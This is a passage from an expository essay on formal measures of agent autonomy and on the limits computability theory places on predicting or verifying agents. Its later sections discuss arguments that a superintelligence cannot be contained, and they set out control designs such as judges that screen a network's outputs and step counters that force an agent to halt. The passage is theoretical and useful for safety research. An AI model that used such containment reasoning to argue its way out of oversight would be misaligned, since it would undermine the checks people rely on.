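A0 = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

The first term is the uncertainty of an observer who sees only the environment, and the second is the uncertainty of one who also knows the agent's state. If the agent is deterministic, S and E settle S′, so the second term is 0 and

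A0 = H(S′|E).

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, uses the same simplification. So a deterministic agent's autonomy in this sense equals the uncertainty of an observer who sees only the environment, and an agent with any autonomy must be unpredictable to that observer. An observer who also knows the agent's program and state has no uncertainty about its next step, however high its autonomy. If the agent is partly random, the first observer's uncertainty equals the agent's autonomy plus its noise.

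When every parcel goes to the far office, the delivery robot's battery passes through the levels 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a visitor who arrives at an unknown moment cannot tell which comes next. A0 is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. The visitor's uncertainty about what the robot will do is smaller, about 0.72 bits, because the robot delivers at four of the five levels and recharges at the other. The engineer, who can read the battery, has no uncertainty about the next level or what the robot will do.

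A0 measures uncertainty about the agent's whole state, including any parts that never affect its actions. If the engineer gave the robot an internal counter that ran from 1 to 12 and controlled nothing, the robot's A0 would rise to log2 60, or about 5.91 bits, but its deliveries would be as predictable as before.

A high A* means that someone who looks only inside the agent learns a lot about its next state, which is almost the opposite of unpredictability. Krakauer and colleagues rely on this when they look for biological individuals in measurements such as chemical concentrations or the firing rates of neurons. They treat a group of variables as an individual to the extent that its past predicts its future, so on their account a cell or an ant colony is autonomous because it is predictable from within.

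Entropy also does not measure how much computation a prediction takes. For a deterministic agent, H(S′|S,E) is 0 even if the engineer would need a week to work out the next state, so the equation measures only the unpredictability that comes from hidden state.

### Estimating autonomy from a record

Calculating these measures directly requires the probability of every combination of states, which takes a great deal of data to estimate. Anil Seth's alternative, G-autonomy, requires less data. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) defines it as how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future made from the past of external variables. One fits two linear equations to the data, one with the variable's own past and one without, and compares their errors. In the usual form of such comparisons, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances.

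Suppose a quantity keeps 80% of its value at each step and also receives a random push with a variance of 1, while nothing outside affects it. The best prediction that ignores its past has an error variance of about 2.78. Using its past reduces the error variance to 1, which gives a score of ln 2.78, or about 1.02. If the quantity kept none of its value, the two variances would be equal, so pure noise again scores 0.

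Seth's method is closely related to the information measures. Transfer entropy is the information that one process's past gives about another's future beyond what the second process's own past gives. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, 2009) shows that comparing the errors of linear predictions is equivalent to measuring transfer entropy when the variables are jointly Gaussian. G-autonomy reverses the roles of the two pasts, measuring what the agent's own past adds to the environment's past in predicting the agent's future. For jointly Gaussian variables, it therefore corresponds to A0 conditioned on the environment's history.

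When the agent's state consists of several variables, *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) recommends combining their prediction errors by taking the determinant of the error covariance matrix. This single number reflects both the size of the errors and how independent they are of one another. Adding up the variances instead can give a different answer when an instrument amplifies one variable more than the rest, even though the agent has not changed.

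Linear prediction can miss nonlinear relationships, however. The XOR machine's next state is uncorrelated with S and with E, so neither linear equation predicts it, and the machine's G-autonomy is 0 even though its A0 is 1 bit. Seth applied G-autonomy to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it.

### Watching and intervening

Even an arbitrarily long record may not show whether the agent or the environment is in control. The lamp machine controls its lamp. Suppose instead that the lamp alternates by itself and the machine copies it one step later. The record is identical, because the lamp and machine still show opposite values and both switch at every step. A0 is therefore 0 and A* is 1 bit in both cases, although only the first machine determines itself.

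One can tell the two machines apart by setting their states by hand. The machine that controls its lamp will go to the opposite of the value it was given, while the one that copies its lamp will go to the lamp's value regardless. *Autonomy* uses this idea to define a "causal" version of the measure, for cases where one knows how agent and environment interact. Calculated from imposed states, A* is 1 bit for the first machine and 0 for the second.

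Albantakis compared observed and causal measures on small artificial agents that evolved in simulation to follow a path. Each agent's brain was a network with up to five sensors, four hidden units and three motor units, all binary and deterministic. Mutation and selection changed both the wiring and what each unit computed. Symbols along the path indicated left and right turns, and the three task conditions differed in what the agent had to remember:

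- two symbols with fixed meanings;
- two symbols whose meanings changed at random between trials, so that the agent had to find out which was which and remember it;
- four symbols with random meanings.

Albantakis ran evolution 50 times in each condition and took one agent from the last generation of each run. All 50 agents completed every path when the meanings were fixed, compared with 31 when there were two random symbols and 16 when there were four. That left 97 successful agents to compare.

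The observed measure, a version of A0 that takes the last four sensor readings as known, was close to 0 bits in the fixed condition and about 1 bit in the other two. It hardly varied among agents with the same task. The extra bit is probably the memory of which symbol means right. The measure was about the same with four symbols as with two, probably because none of the agents in the four-symbol condition used both of the sensors that encoded the symbols, and two of the 16 used neither.

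For the causal version, Albantakis calculated what each network would do if its units were set to every possible combination of values, all equally likely. These scores were also lower in the fixed condition, but they differed substantially between agents with the same task. The share of an agent's movements that its hidden units directly caused also differed substantially between these agents, and it did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy.

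Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can have very different degrees of autonomy. The experiment supports this only in part, because the agents all completed the paths but varied in their moves and strategies. The conclusion also follows from the causal measure itself, which depends partly on states that an agent never enters during its task, much as the delivery robot's program includes a rule for level 3 that may never appear in the receptionist's log. Two agents could therefore be equally predictable on the path and still differ in causal autonomy. All 97 agents were deterministic, so anyone who knew an agent's wiring, present state and sensor readings could have predicted its next move.

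### Autonomy during training

Ingel and colleagues applied the measures to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to know whether an agent becomes more or less autonomous as it learns.

In their first environment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and collected food that appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. At each step, the food had a 4% chance of vanishing in one version and a 10% chance in the other. The best policy is to chase the food every time in the first version, but only when it is close in the second. The agent had no memory, so the researchers defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. They regarded A* as the more suitable measure because the agent changes its environment by eating.

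Both autonomy measures fell as the agent approached the best policy, while the closure measure A* − A0 rose. Ingel and colleagues suggest that good policies leave less freedom than bad ones. If an agent always chases the food, anyone who knows where the food is can predict the agent's destination. Ingel and colleagues' discussion describes the trend slightly differently, as a rise through most of training followed by a fall at the end. They also caution against treating the rise in closure as evidence that the agent was learning to model its surroundings, because the agent's "state" was just a destination that increasingly matched the food's position.

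The second environment required memory. An agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1, but the environment hid the pattern for some repetitions. Ingel and colleagues tried 11 hiding probabilities from 0 to 1 and trained the agent from 30 random starting points for each. The agent's actions did not affect the environment, so they used A0. In one run, with the pattern hidden 90% of the time, the agent was at first right about two thirds of the time, which it could achieve by always choosing 1. By the end of training it was nearly always right.

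Whether hiding the pattern made agents more autonomous depends on how one expresses the result. In bits, A0 fell as the pattern was visible less often. As a share of all the information that agent and environment gave about the agent's next state, it rose almost steadily, and it exceeded half when the environment hid the pattern more than half the time. For example, if the total drops from 2 bits to 1 while A0 drops from 0.8 to 0.7, autonomy falls in absolute terms but rises from 40% to 70% of the total. The researchers prefer the share, which matches the intuition that an agent with little to see must rely on itself. But the number of bits, rather than the share, measures the uncertainty of an observer who sees only the environment.

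The exact values also call for some caution, because small samples tend to inflate mutual information. Each estimate came from 600 time steps, but with the agent's memory sorted into 15 bins and the environment in one of six states, there are 1,350 possible combinations of present memory, next memory and environment.

The measures helped predict how agents would cope with a change. When the researchers replaced 20% of the visible symbols with wrong ones, the agents whose next state depended more on their own memory tended to do better, especially if they had trained with the pattern mostly hidden. When the researchers replaced the whole pattern with 2, 2, 2, most agents copied the new pattern whenever they could see it and went back to the old one whenever they could not.

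### Where the agent ends

Moving the agent's boundary can change the result of these calculations. The copying machine has no autonomy when the coin is part of its environment, but the machine and coin together have 1 bit of autonomy, because the present toss determines the machine's next state. *Autonomy* tests the measure on gliders in the Game of Life, which are patterns that travel across a grid of cells although no cell moves. It is far from obvious what to count as the agent in this case.

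Modern software raises the same problem. Suppose a language model's only memory between calls is a file of notes. If we count the file as part of the environment, A0 is 0 because the model carries no state of its own, but if we count it as part of the agent, A0 can be high. An observer who can read the file can predict the model equally well in either case.

Krakauer and colleagues propose to calculate the boundary by starting with a few variables and adding others until enlarging the system no longer makes its future more predictable from its own state. They prove that both autonomy measures never fall as the system grows, so there may be no clear point at which to stop. Two alternating machines on different continents have 1 bit of autonomy each and 2 bits together, so adding the second to the first counts as an improvement even though neither affects the other. Albantakis makes a similar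 criticism of measures of closure, which may give much the same result for two independent modules as for one unified system. Integrated information, one alternative that Albantakis examines, is above 0 only if the parts of a system constrain one another.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) treats closure as a hypothesis about a particular model of a system, which investigators should test by intervening. If the result depends strongly on the boundary, the level of detail or the time scale, they should specify again what they are studying.

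### Joint information

The XOR machine is a problem for both measures. Its A0 is 1 bit and its A* is 0, but neither value seems clearly right, because the machine's next state depends on the machine and the environment together, not on either alone. Such joint information is called synergy.

Ingel and colleagues separate it out with a technique called partial information decomposition. It divides the information about the agent's next state into a part that only the agent's state provides, a part that only the environment provides, a part that either would provide (shared), and a part that requires both (synergy). In these terms,

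A0 = unique to the agent + synergy,

A* = unique to the agent + shared,

A* − A0 = shared − synergy.

The alternating machine's bit is unique to the agent, the copying machine's is unique to the environment, the lamp machine's is shared, and the XOR machine's is synergy. Researchers have not agreed on a general way to calculate the four parts, but in these simple cases the sums allow only one answer.

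Ingel and colleagues lean towards counting only the part unique to the agent, because they see autonomy as more about what the agent alone determines than about whether one needs to look inside it, but they leave the question open. The argument for including synergy is strongest if the purpose is prediction, since an observer who sees only the coin is as uncertain about the XOR machine as about the alternating one. Excluding it makes more sense if the purpose is to establish who is responsible for the result. Krakauer and colleagues write in one place that A* − A0 should be high when an individual and its environment interact synergistically, but by their own formulas synergy makes it negative.

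### Memory of the environment

An agent can also score as autonomous just by storing past inputs from its environment. Suppose a machine has two cells. At each step it moves the contents of the first cell to the second and copies the environment's latest coin toss into the first. An observer who sees only the present toss knows what the first cell will hold next but not what the second will hold, so A0 is 1 bit. An observer who also recorded the previous toss knows both, so the measured autonomy falls to zero.

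The evolved agents' extra bit may be of this kind. Albantakis suggests it would shrink towards 0 if the measure took more than four past sensor readings into account, because the agents had learned the meanings of the symbols from the environment. With a long enough history, the measure may pick up only random noise inside the agent. Albantakis thinks it would be a mistake to discount memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from reacting to whatever is in front of it. A 2009 summary of *Autonomy* likewise reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

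A deterministic agent's present state follows from its starting state and everything that has reached it since, so an observer with a complete record of the environment can be uncertain only about how the agent started. If the observer also knows the program and the starting state, they can calculate the agent's present state without looking inside it.

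## Whether any general method can foretell an agent's decisions

An observer who has an agent's program, starting state and inputs can calculate what it does at any particular step, but working through the steps cannot always settle whether it will ever do X. A proof based on Turing's ideas shows that no single method answers this question correctly for every agent. Related theorems limit how little computation anyone can use to answer whether an agent will do X by a given step. These results are narrower than the claim that intelligent machines are unpredictable, which people often cite them to prove.

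### The halting problem

Suppose someone claims to have written a tester. For any program and any input, it always works out in a finite time whether the program eventually stops when it runs on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof that nobody can write such a tester. The proof uses the tester as a component of another program, q:

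1. q receives the text of some program p.
2. q uses the tester to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops.

When q is run on its own text, it loops forever if the tester's answer is that it will stop, and stops at once if the answer is that it will never stop, so the tester is wrong in both cases. The proof does not depend on how the tester works, so it also rules out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

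People usually credit this proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that his 1936 paper never mentions halting and that he designed his machines to print digits forever. They find the familiar argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. One of the problems Turing did prove undecidable, whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, is closer to what an observer wants to know about an agent. A method that solved this printing problem would also solve the halting problem, and vice versa.

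### From halting to acting

Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot a computer with unlimited memory and loads it with an arbitrary program T and input I. The robot stands still while it runs T on I, and it opens a fire door if and only if T stops. A general test for whether an agent will ever open the door would therefore also determine whether T stops. Because T and I are arbitrary, the test would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. The same construction works for any action X, as long as running T cannot itself cause X.

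It is easier to confirm that a program will perform a forbidden action than that it never will. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who checks programs before they run. If a program will at some point perform the action, simulating it for long enough reveals this. But no reliable method can eventually identify every program that never performs the action. If one existed, the gatekeeper could solve the halting problem by alternating between that method and the simulation until one of them gave a result.

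Duties are harder to check than prohibitions. If a program must eventually answer every request, no reliable method can confirm compliance in every program that complies, or failure in every program that fails. An unanswered request may still get an answer later, and a program that has answered every request so far may not answer the next.

Even when a program is short and easy to read, it can be hard to tell whether it is harmless. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproved, states that no such number exists, and mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10^18. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, and simulating its first million steps does not settle whether it is.

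### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost any question about what a program computes. A program computes a function, which is undefined for any input on which the program never stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem in terms of these functions. Let P be a set that contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Then no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to P.

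For example, let P contain only the function that doubles its input. For any program T and input I, one can write a program that takes a number n, runs T on I without outputting anything, and then outputs 2n. This program doubles every number if T stops on I, and outputs nothing if T never stops. A general test for whether a program doubles its input would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other P that excludes the function with no outputs if one replaces the doubling step with a program whose function is in P. If P includes the function with no outputs, one can apply the argument to the functions outside P, because a test for being in P is also a test for being outside it.

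Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written, how long it takes or which internal states it passes through. Two programs can differ in these respects and still compute the same function. Some of these properties are easy to determine. To use Gumbau Mezquita's example, we can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them. The theorem does not strictly cover the question "Does this neural network-based AI ever reach a certain internal state?", although *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) lists it among those the theorem covers. The halting argument, however, directly rules out a general test for that question.

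An agent keeps exchanging signals with its environment rather than turning one input into one output. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows that Rice's theorem still applies if one treats the history of this exchange as the output of a function, with the task description and any random numbers involved as its input.

### All agents and one agent

Undecidability is a property of an infinite class of questions, so it never applies to a single question about one deterministic agent in one starting state. Whether the Goldbach program will ever open the safe has one correct answer, so either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a method that gets it right. Nobody knows which, but a mathematician could settle that with a proof of Goldbach's conjecture or a counterexample.

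One agent can still raise an infinite class of questions if it can start in infinitely many ways. Davis stated his halting problem for a single fixed machine, and Hamkins and Nenu note that if this machine can run every other program, its halting problem is as hard as the general one. An owner who lets strangers load any program into the robot therefore faces the general halting problem even for one robot.

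The theorems also do not show how often hard cases occur. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Simulating each program for 64 steps missed only two of these, and 128 steps missed none. The error rate may be slightly too low because it excludes programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine.

Programs that people write are often predictable too. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each one stops on all inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for those that may not, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But when it correctly identified a program that could run forever, it produced a valid proof only about 41% of the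 time. The models did worse on longer programs. Every program in the competition had a known answer, so the test excluded programs for which nobody can determine the answer.

### Lloyd's deciders

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the halting argument to anything that makes decisions, from a dog to a telephone. It assumes that a decider obeys the laws of physics and that a Turing machine can simulate those laws, with a random or quantum component if necessary. Each decider d is then a Turing machine that takes a description k of a yes/no decision. It outputs d(k) = 1 for yes or d(k) = 0 for no, or it never reaches a decision.

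A perfect predictor would compute the function

f(d, k) = d(k) if d reaches a decision on k, and F (for "fail") if it does not.

No program can predict what every decider will decide on every input, because it would have to determine whether the decider ever reaches a decision, which would solve the halting problem. This holds even if the deciders are deterministic, because the argument does not rely on chance. Lloyd notes that one can still predict some deciders all of the time and all deciders some of the time.

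Real deciders, however, have limited time. A dog that has not decided to flee by the time its opponent arrives has to fight. Lloyd therefore sets a time limit T, which grows with the combined length of the descriptions of the decider and the decision, and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. This makes f computable, because a predictor can simulate the decider until the limit. The remaining question is whether a general method can predict the decision faster than this simulation.

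The answer comes from a diagonal argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which says roughly that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. Suppose that a table has a row for every decider that works within the time limit, and a column for every decision. The top left corner might look like this:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 |
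|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

The entries on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. A contrary decider, g, reverses them and answers no, yes, no. It differs from decider 1 on decision 1, from decider 2 on decision 2, and so on down the table, so g cannot be in any row. Suppose a predictor could work out every entry within the deciders' time limit. Then g could also answer decision k within that limit, by running the predictor on the kth diagonal entry and reversing the result, so g would have a row in the table. This is a contradiction, so any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the limit.

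Lloyd's sketch ignores the few steps that g needs to copy its input and reverse the answer. Pérez-Acle gives a version that counts such steps. On an idealised computer that can simulate programs efficiently, any method that always correctly predicts whether a program will do X within T steps must, for some programs, take a number of steps at least roughly proportional to T. These programs can be very short, because their text only has to contain the method, a few instructions and the number T.

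Pérez-Acle also built such programs for eight checking methods and tried limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that simulated each program up to the limit was always correct. The other seven were wrong every time about the programs built to defeat them. One of the seven simulated only half the permitted steps, and the program built to defeat it opened the safe three steps after the halfway point.

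The bound follows from a proved theorem, so no future algorithm can overturn it. Many other claims that a prediction would take too long depend on conjectures. For example, Gumbau Mezquita's argument that checking some finite agents is infeasible assumes the unproven conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory cannot be solved in a modest amount of time.

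The theorem, however, concerns the worst case for a method that works on every decider, and it establishes nothing about averages or about a particular decider. It therefore does not support Lloyd's claim that anyone who wants to predict people's decisions must on average put in at least as much computation as the people do. When all parcels go to the far office, for example, the engineer predicts the delivery robot's millionth step by dividing by 5. Lloyd also supplies a human counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu at length and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife, who did not need a method that worked for every diner, had known all along what the order would be.

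The theorem's limit is also on steps rather than seconds, so an observer whose computer runs ten times as fast as the decider can simulate the entire decision and get the answer first. Lloyd imagines this happening to people if neuroscientists ever simulate a brain faster than it runs.

### Foretelling one's own decision

Lloyd applies the argument to self-knowledge by considering deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves. Such a decider takes two inputs, a description of a decider and a description of a decision. If the first is blank, it makes the decision itself, and otherwise it simulates the decider described. When the first input describes the decider itself, the diagonal argument applies again. Without a time limit, no such decider can answer every question about its own future decisions. Lloyd concludes that a decider with a time limit takes longer to work out in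 advance what it will decide than to make the decision.

Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if the world is deterministic, since they do not know what they will decide until they have thought it through. This can be true even if someone else, such as a neuroscientist monitoring their brains, can predict the decision before they make it.

The "Turing test" of the title is a set of questions that deciders put to themselves:

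1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass, as long as someone can add memory when it needs more. A simple device with the four answers wired in would also pass, but Lloyd sees no harm in this, because the test only gives deciders information about themselves.

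According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out foretelling all decisions but not foretelling most of them. Someone who orders the same lunch every day, for example, can honestly claim to know tomorrow's order.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, doubt that the speed of prediction has anything to do with free will. They imagine a sealed computer that simulates a cook named John and predicts what he will make for breakfast. John's freedom should not depend on whether the computer finishes half an hour before breakfast or some time after it. They also cite Selmer Bringsjord's objection that a will can appear free without being free, which he made to a similar argument by Wolfram. Lloyd could accept this objection, since his paper tries to explain the impression of freedom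 and leaves open whether it is an illusion. An observer who wants to act on the forecast, however, needs the computer to finish before breakfast.

### Programs that might harm people

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) always determines correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. They then define a program, HaltHarm, that runs any given program T on an input I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem. Because that problem is unsolvable, Harm cannot exist.

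This is the same argument as the one about the robot and the fire door, but with a more harmful action. Concluding that nobody can contain a superintelligence takes two more steps, and both are open to question.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that blocks a program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. Blocking every program would prevent all harm but wouldn't meet this definition, and neither would blocking every program that nobody has proved harmless. The theorem rules out a perfect sorting of harmful programs from harmless ones. People could still prevent harm from a superintelligence if they were willing to block some harmless programs.

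The other is the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, disputes that this ability would make it unpredictable. Engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do even though no procedure can check every program, just as people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended and dangerous consequences, but denies that computability theory is the cause.

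Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They write that formal verification, proving that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete programming language and the state of the world as its input. But a program in a Turing-complete language can still be very simple, like CSER's example, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

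*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* contains the even stronger claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. But being able to run a program does not mean that a system will run it. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues has more force for an agent that executes whatever code its users submit, because its owner does have to deal with arbitrary programs. Even then, they concede that approximate methods can make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

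### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every AI system and conclude that designers should build only systems they can check. They start with a feed-forward neural network, which performs a fixed number of calculations for each input and therefore always finishes. Suppose people have also written a judge, a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, one can check the network by running it on all 2^L inputs and applying the judge each time. This takes about a million runs for L = 20, but 2^10,000 runs for a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, more than any computer could complete.

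They therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the network produces it and replacing any that fails with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs without anyone having to understand the network. However, the guarantee depends on the judge being correct, and Melo and colleagues say writing the judge is the main difficulty.

The guarantee can also fail when the network is part of a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so developers limit the number of pieces. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may still never finish, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a certain number of steps.

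They write that once halting is decidable, other properties of the system, including its alignment with human goals, become decidable as well. This is correct when input size is limited, as in their neural network, but not when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent receives a number n, runs an arbitrary program T for n steps, does X if T has stopped by then, and halts. The agent halts on every input, and it does X on some input if and only if T eventually stops. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every T, whether the agent could ever do X. A designer has to limit the inputs as well as the running time to make the question decidable.

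Melo and colleagues also caution that knowing a machine always halts makes it possible to determine whether the machine is safe, but does not guarantee that it is.

### Finite memory

Every real computer has finite memory, so these theorems about machines with unlimited memory don't strictly apply to it. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it is deterministic and receives no further input, simulating it for 2^m steps is enough to determine whether it will ever do X, much as 77 steps were enough for the robot with the repeating list of parcels.

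The usual reply is that 2^m, the number of possible states of m bits of memory, can be enormous. Melo and colleagues contrast 2^80 states, which they consider manageable, with 2^1,000,000. A supercomputer checking 10^18 states per second would get through 2^80 in two weeks. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, far less than a phone's memory, but 2^1,000,000 has more than 300,000 digits.

This reply shows only that trying every state is infeasible, and a cleverer method might still work. Pérez-Acle addresses this possibility by reusing the contrary program with a limit of 2^m steps. Under the same assumptions as before, any method that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must take roughly 2^m steps on some of them. It must also use more than m bits of memory, apart from an allowance for the length of its own program. An observer with a general method therefore needs a bigger computer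 than the agent has. Melo and colleagues add that checking the observer's computer would require an even bigger one.

These results again describe worst cases. Running the delivery robot's program on a chip with a megabyte of memory would not make the robot harder to predict. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise treats such results as limits on a general procedure for certifying systems, which leave open the possibility that many restricted systems are easy to verify.

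Gumbau Mezquita tries to restore full undecidability for finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this matters for an AI that modifies itself, because nobody knows which configuration it will turn into, but grants that safety is decidable for any single finite system. An agent that rewrites its own program within a fixed memory of m bits still has at most 2^m states, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem adds a difficulty only if the agent can acquire more memory without limit.

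### Which questions the theorems reach

All these proofs assume an observer who knows the agent's program, state and inputs, so they apply mainly to the engineer. The visitor and the receptionist usually fail to predict the agent before these limits matter, because they lack that information. If they had it, they would face the same limits as the engineer.

The theorems do not rule out predicting the agent's next action if each step is a short calculation, such as comparing a battery level with 3. But if the agent can deliberate with no time limit before acting, as Lloyd's deciders can, predicting its next action includes predicting whether it will ever finish deliberating, and no general method can do that.

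Simulating the agent is always enough to compute what it will do at step t. The time-limited theorem rules out a general method that is always much faster, though a particular agent may still have a shortcut. Computational irreducibility concerns agents without such a shortcut.

No general method can determine whether an agent will ever do X if its memory is unlimited. If its memory is large but finite, a general method exists but is far too slow to use. The same is true of verifying that an agent avoids X in all circumstances. Both problems are hard because the method must work for every possible agent. An engineer who must approve every harmless program that users submit, and no harmful ones, faces this difficulty, while an engineer checking one robot with eleven battery levels does not.

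## The argument that autonomy itself makes an agent unpredictable

The limits on general methods apply to all programs, autonomous or not. Some writers make the stronger claim that autonomy alone makes an agent unpredictable, even to an observer who knows its program and present state. Wolfram suggested that people seem free because nobody can calculate their decisions without going through the whole computation. Azadi goes further and tries to prove that some questions about the future of every truly autonomous system are undecidable. The proof fails, but its gaps help show what an agent needs, besides autonomy, before such questions become undecidable.

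### Processes without a shortcut

Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility by studying cellular automata. The simplest kind consists of a row of black and white cells and a rule that determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have 8 possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. If the first row has one black cell, the pattern grows by at most one cell on each side per step, so working out row n by following the rule takes about n² single-cell updates.

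Some rules allow a later row to be calculated without calculating all the rows before it. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. If the pattern starts from one black cell, every row whose number is a power of 2 is white except at its two ends. Anyone who knows this can draw row 1,048,576, which is row 2²⁰, without drawing the earlier rows. Zwirn and Delahaye note that any row n of this automaton can be calculated directly in time proportional to n rather than n². Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. The rows look disordered, and Zwirn and Delahaye found no comparable shortcut.

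Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no shortcut for predicting what they will do, and thought this might be true of people. Even if every component of a brain follows definite laws, its overall behaviour could be an irreducible computation. Wolfram called this irreducibility "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will".

### Defining irreducibility

Wolfram did not define irreducibility exactly. Zwirn and Delahaye call an automaton irreducible if every method of reaching row n stays close to the automaton's own sequence of rows. Requiring a method to go through those exact rows would be too strict, because somebody could run a negative of the automaton, with black and white swapped, and swap the colours back at the end. This would save no work, even though it skips the automaton's own earlier rows.

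They define irreducibility for any function f that takes a whole number n and returns another, such as a row of an automaton written as a binary number:

- A machine enumerates f if, on its way to f(n), it writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order.
- A machine approximates an enumeration if it writes down other results instead, and one fixed program can quickly convert the first into f(1), the second into f(2), and so on.
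- The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it works through such an approximation.

Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, also defines "quickly": each conversion may take about one nth of the time that the fastest machine needs to compute f(n). For an automaton that takes n² steps, this is about n steps, enough to swap the colours of a whole row. The original definition allowed a smaller order of time, too little even to write the row down.

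It follows that no machine can compute an irreducible function f faster than the fastest enumeration by more than a constant factor. Any machine that computes f can be modified to convert and write down each intermediate result as it reaches it. These extra steps lengthen the total time by at most a constant factor. The modified machine enumerates f, so it can't be faster than the fastest enumeration, and the original machine can therefore be faster by at most a constant factor.

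The result is only useful if we can show that particular functions are irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye left this open and listed some candidates, including rule 30, rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. But the powers of 2 have a shortcut, because a machine can get from 2 to 2^1,024 by squaring ten times, skipping most of the powers in between. Zwirn later described the same kind of shortcut for powers of 3. One newer candidate, based on the Game of Life, counts how many of the first n starting patterns on a list are still alive after n steps. The only way to find out seems to be to run them all, but Zwirn had no proof of this, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still refers to "possible candidates".

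*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) proves that one physical system is irreducible. The system combines a Turing machine with an experiment in which a particle bounces off a sharp wedge. Like Moore's particle, it has no goals, so irreducibility does not require autonomy.

Even where irreducibility holds, some prediction remains possible. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that irreducibility excludes prediction only by the highest standards, such as perfect precision or success over unlimited time. One program may do several times as much work as another even though their running times grow at the same rate, so the more efficient program can predict the other's output. An observer may also accept less detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that merging neighbouring cells into blocks can turn an apparently irreducible automaton into a simple one, although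 Zwirn notes that this does not seem to work for rule 30.

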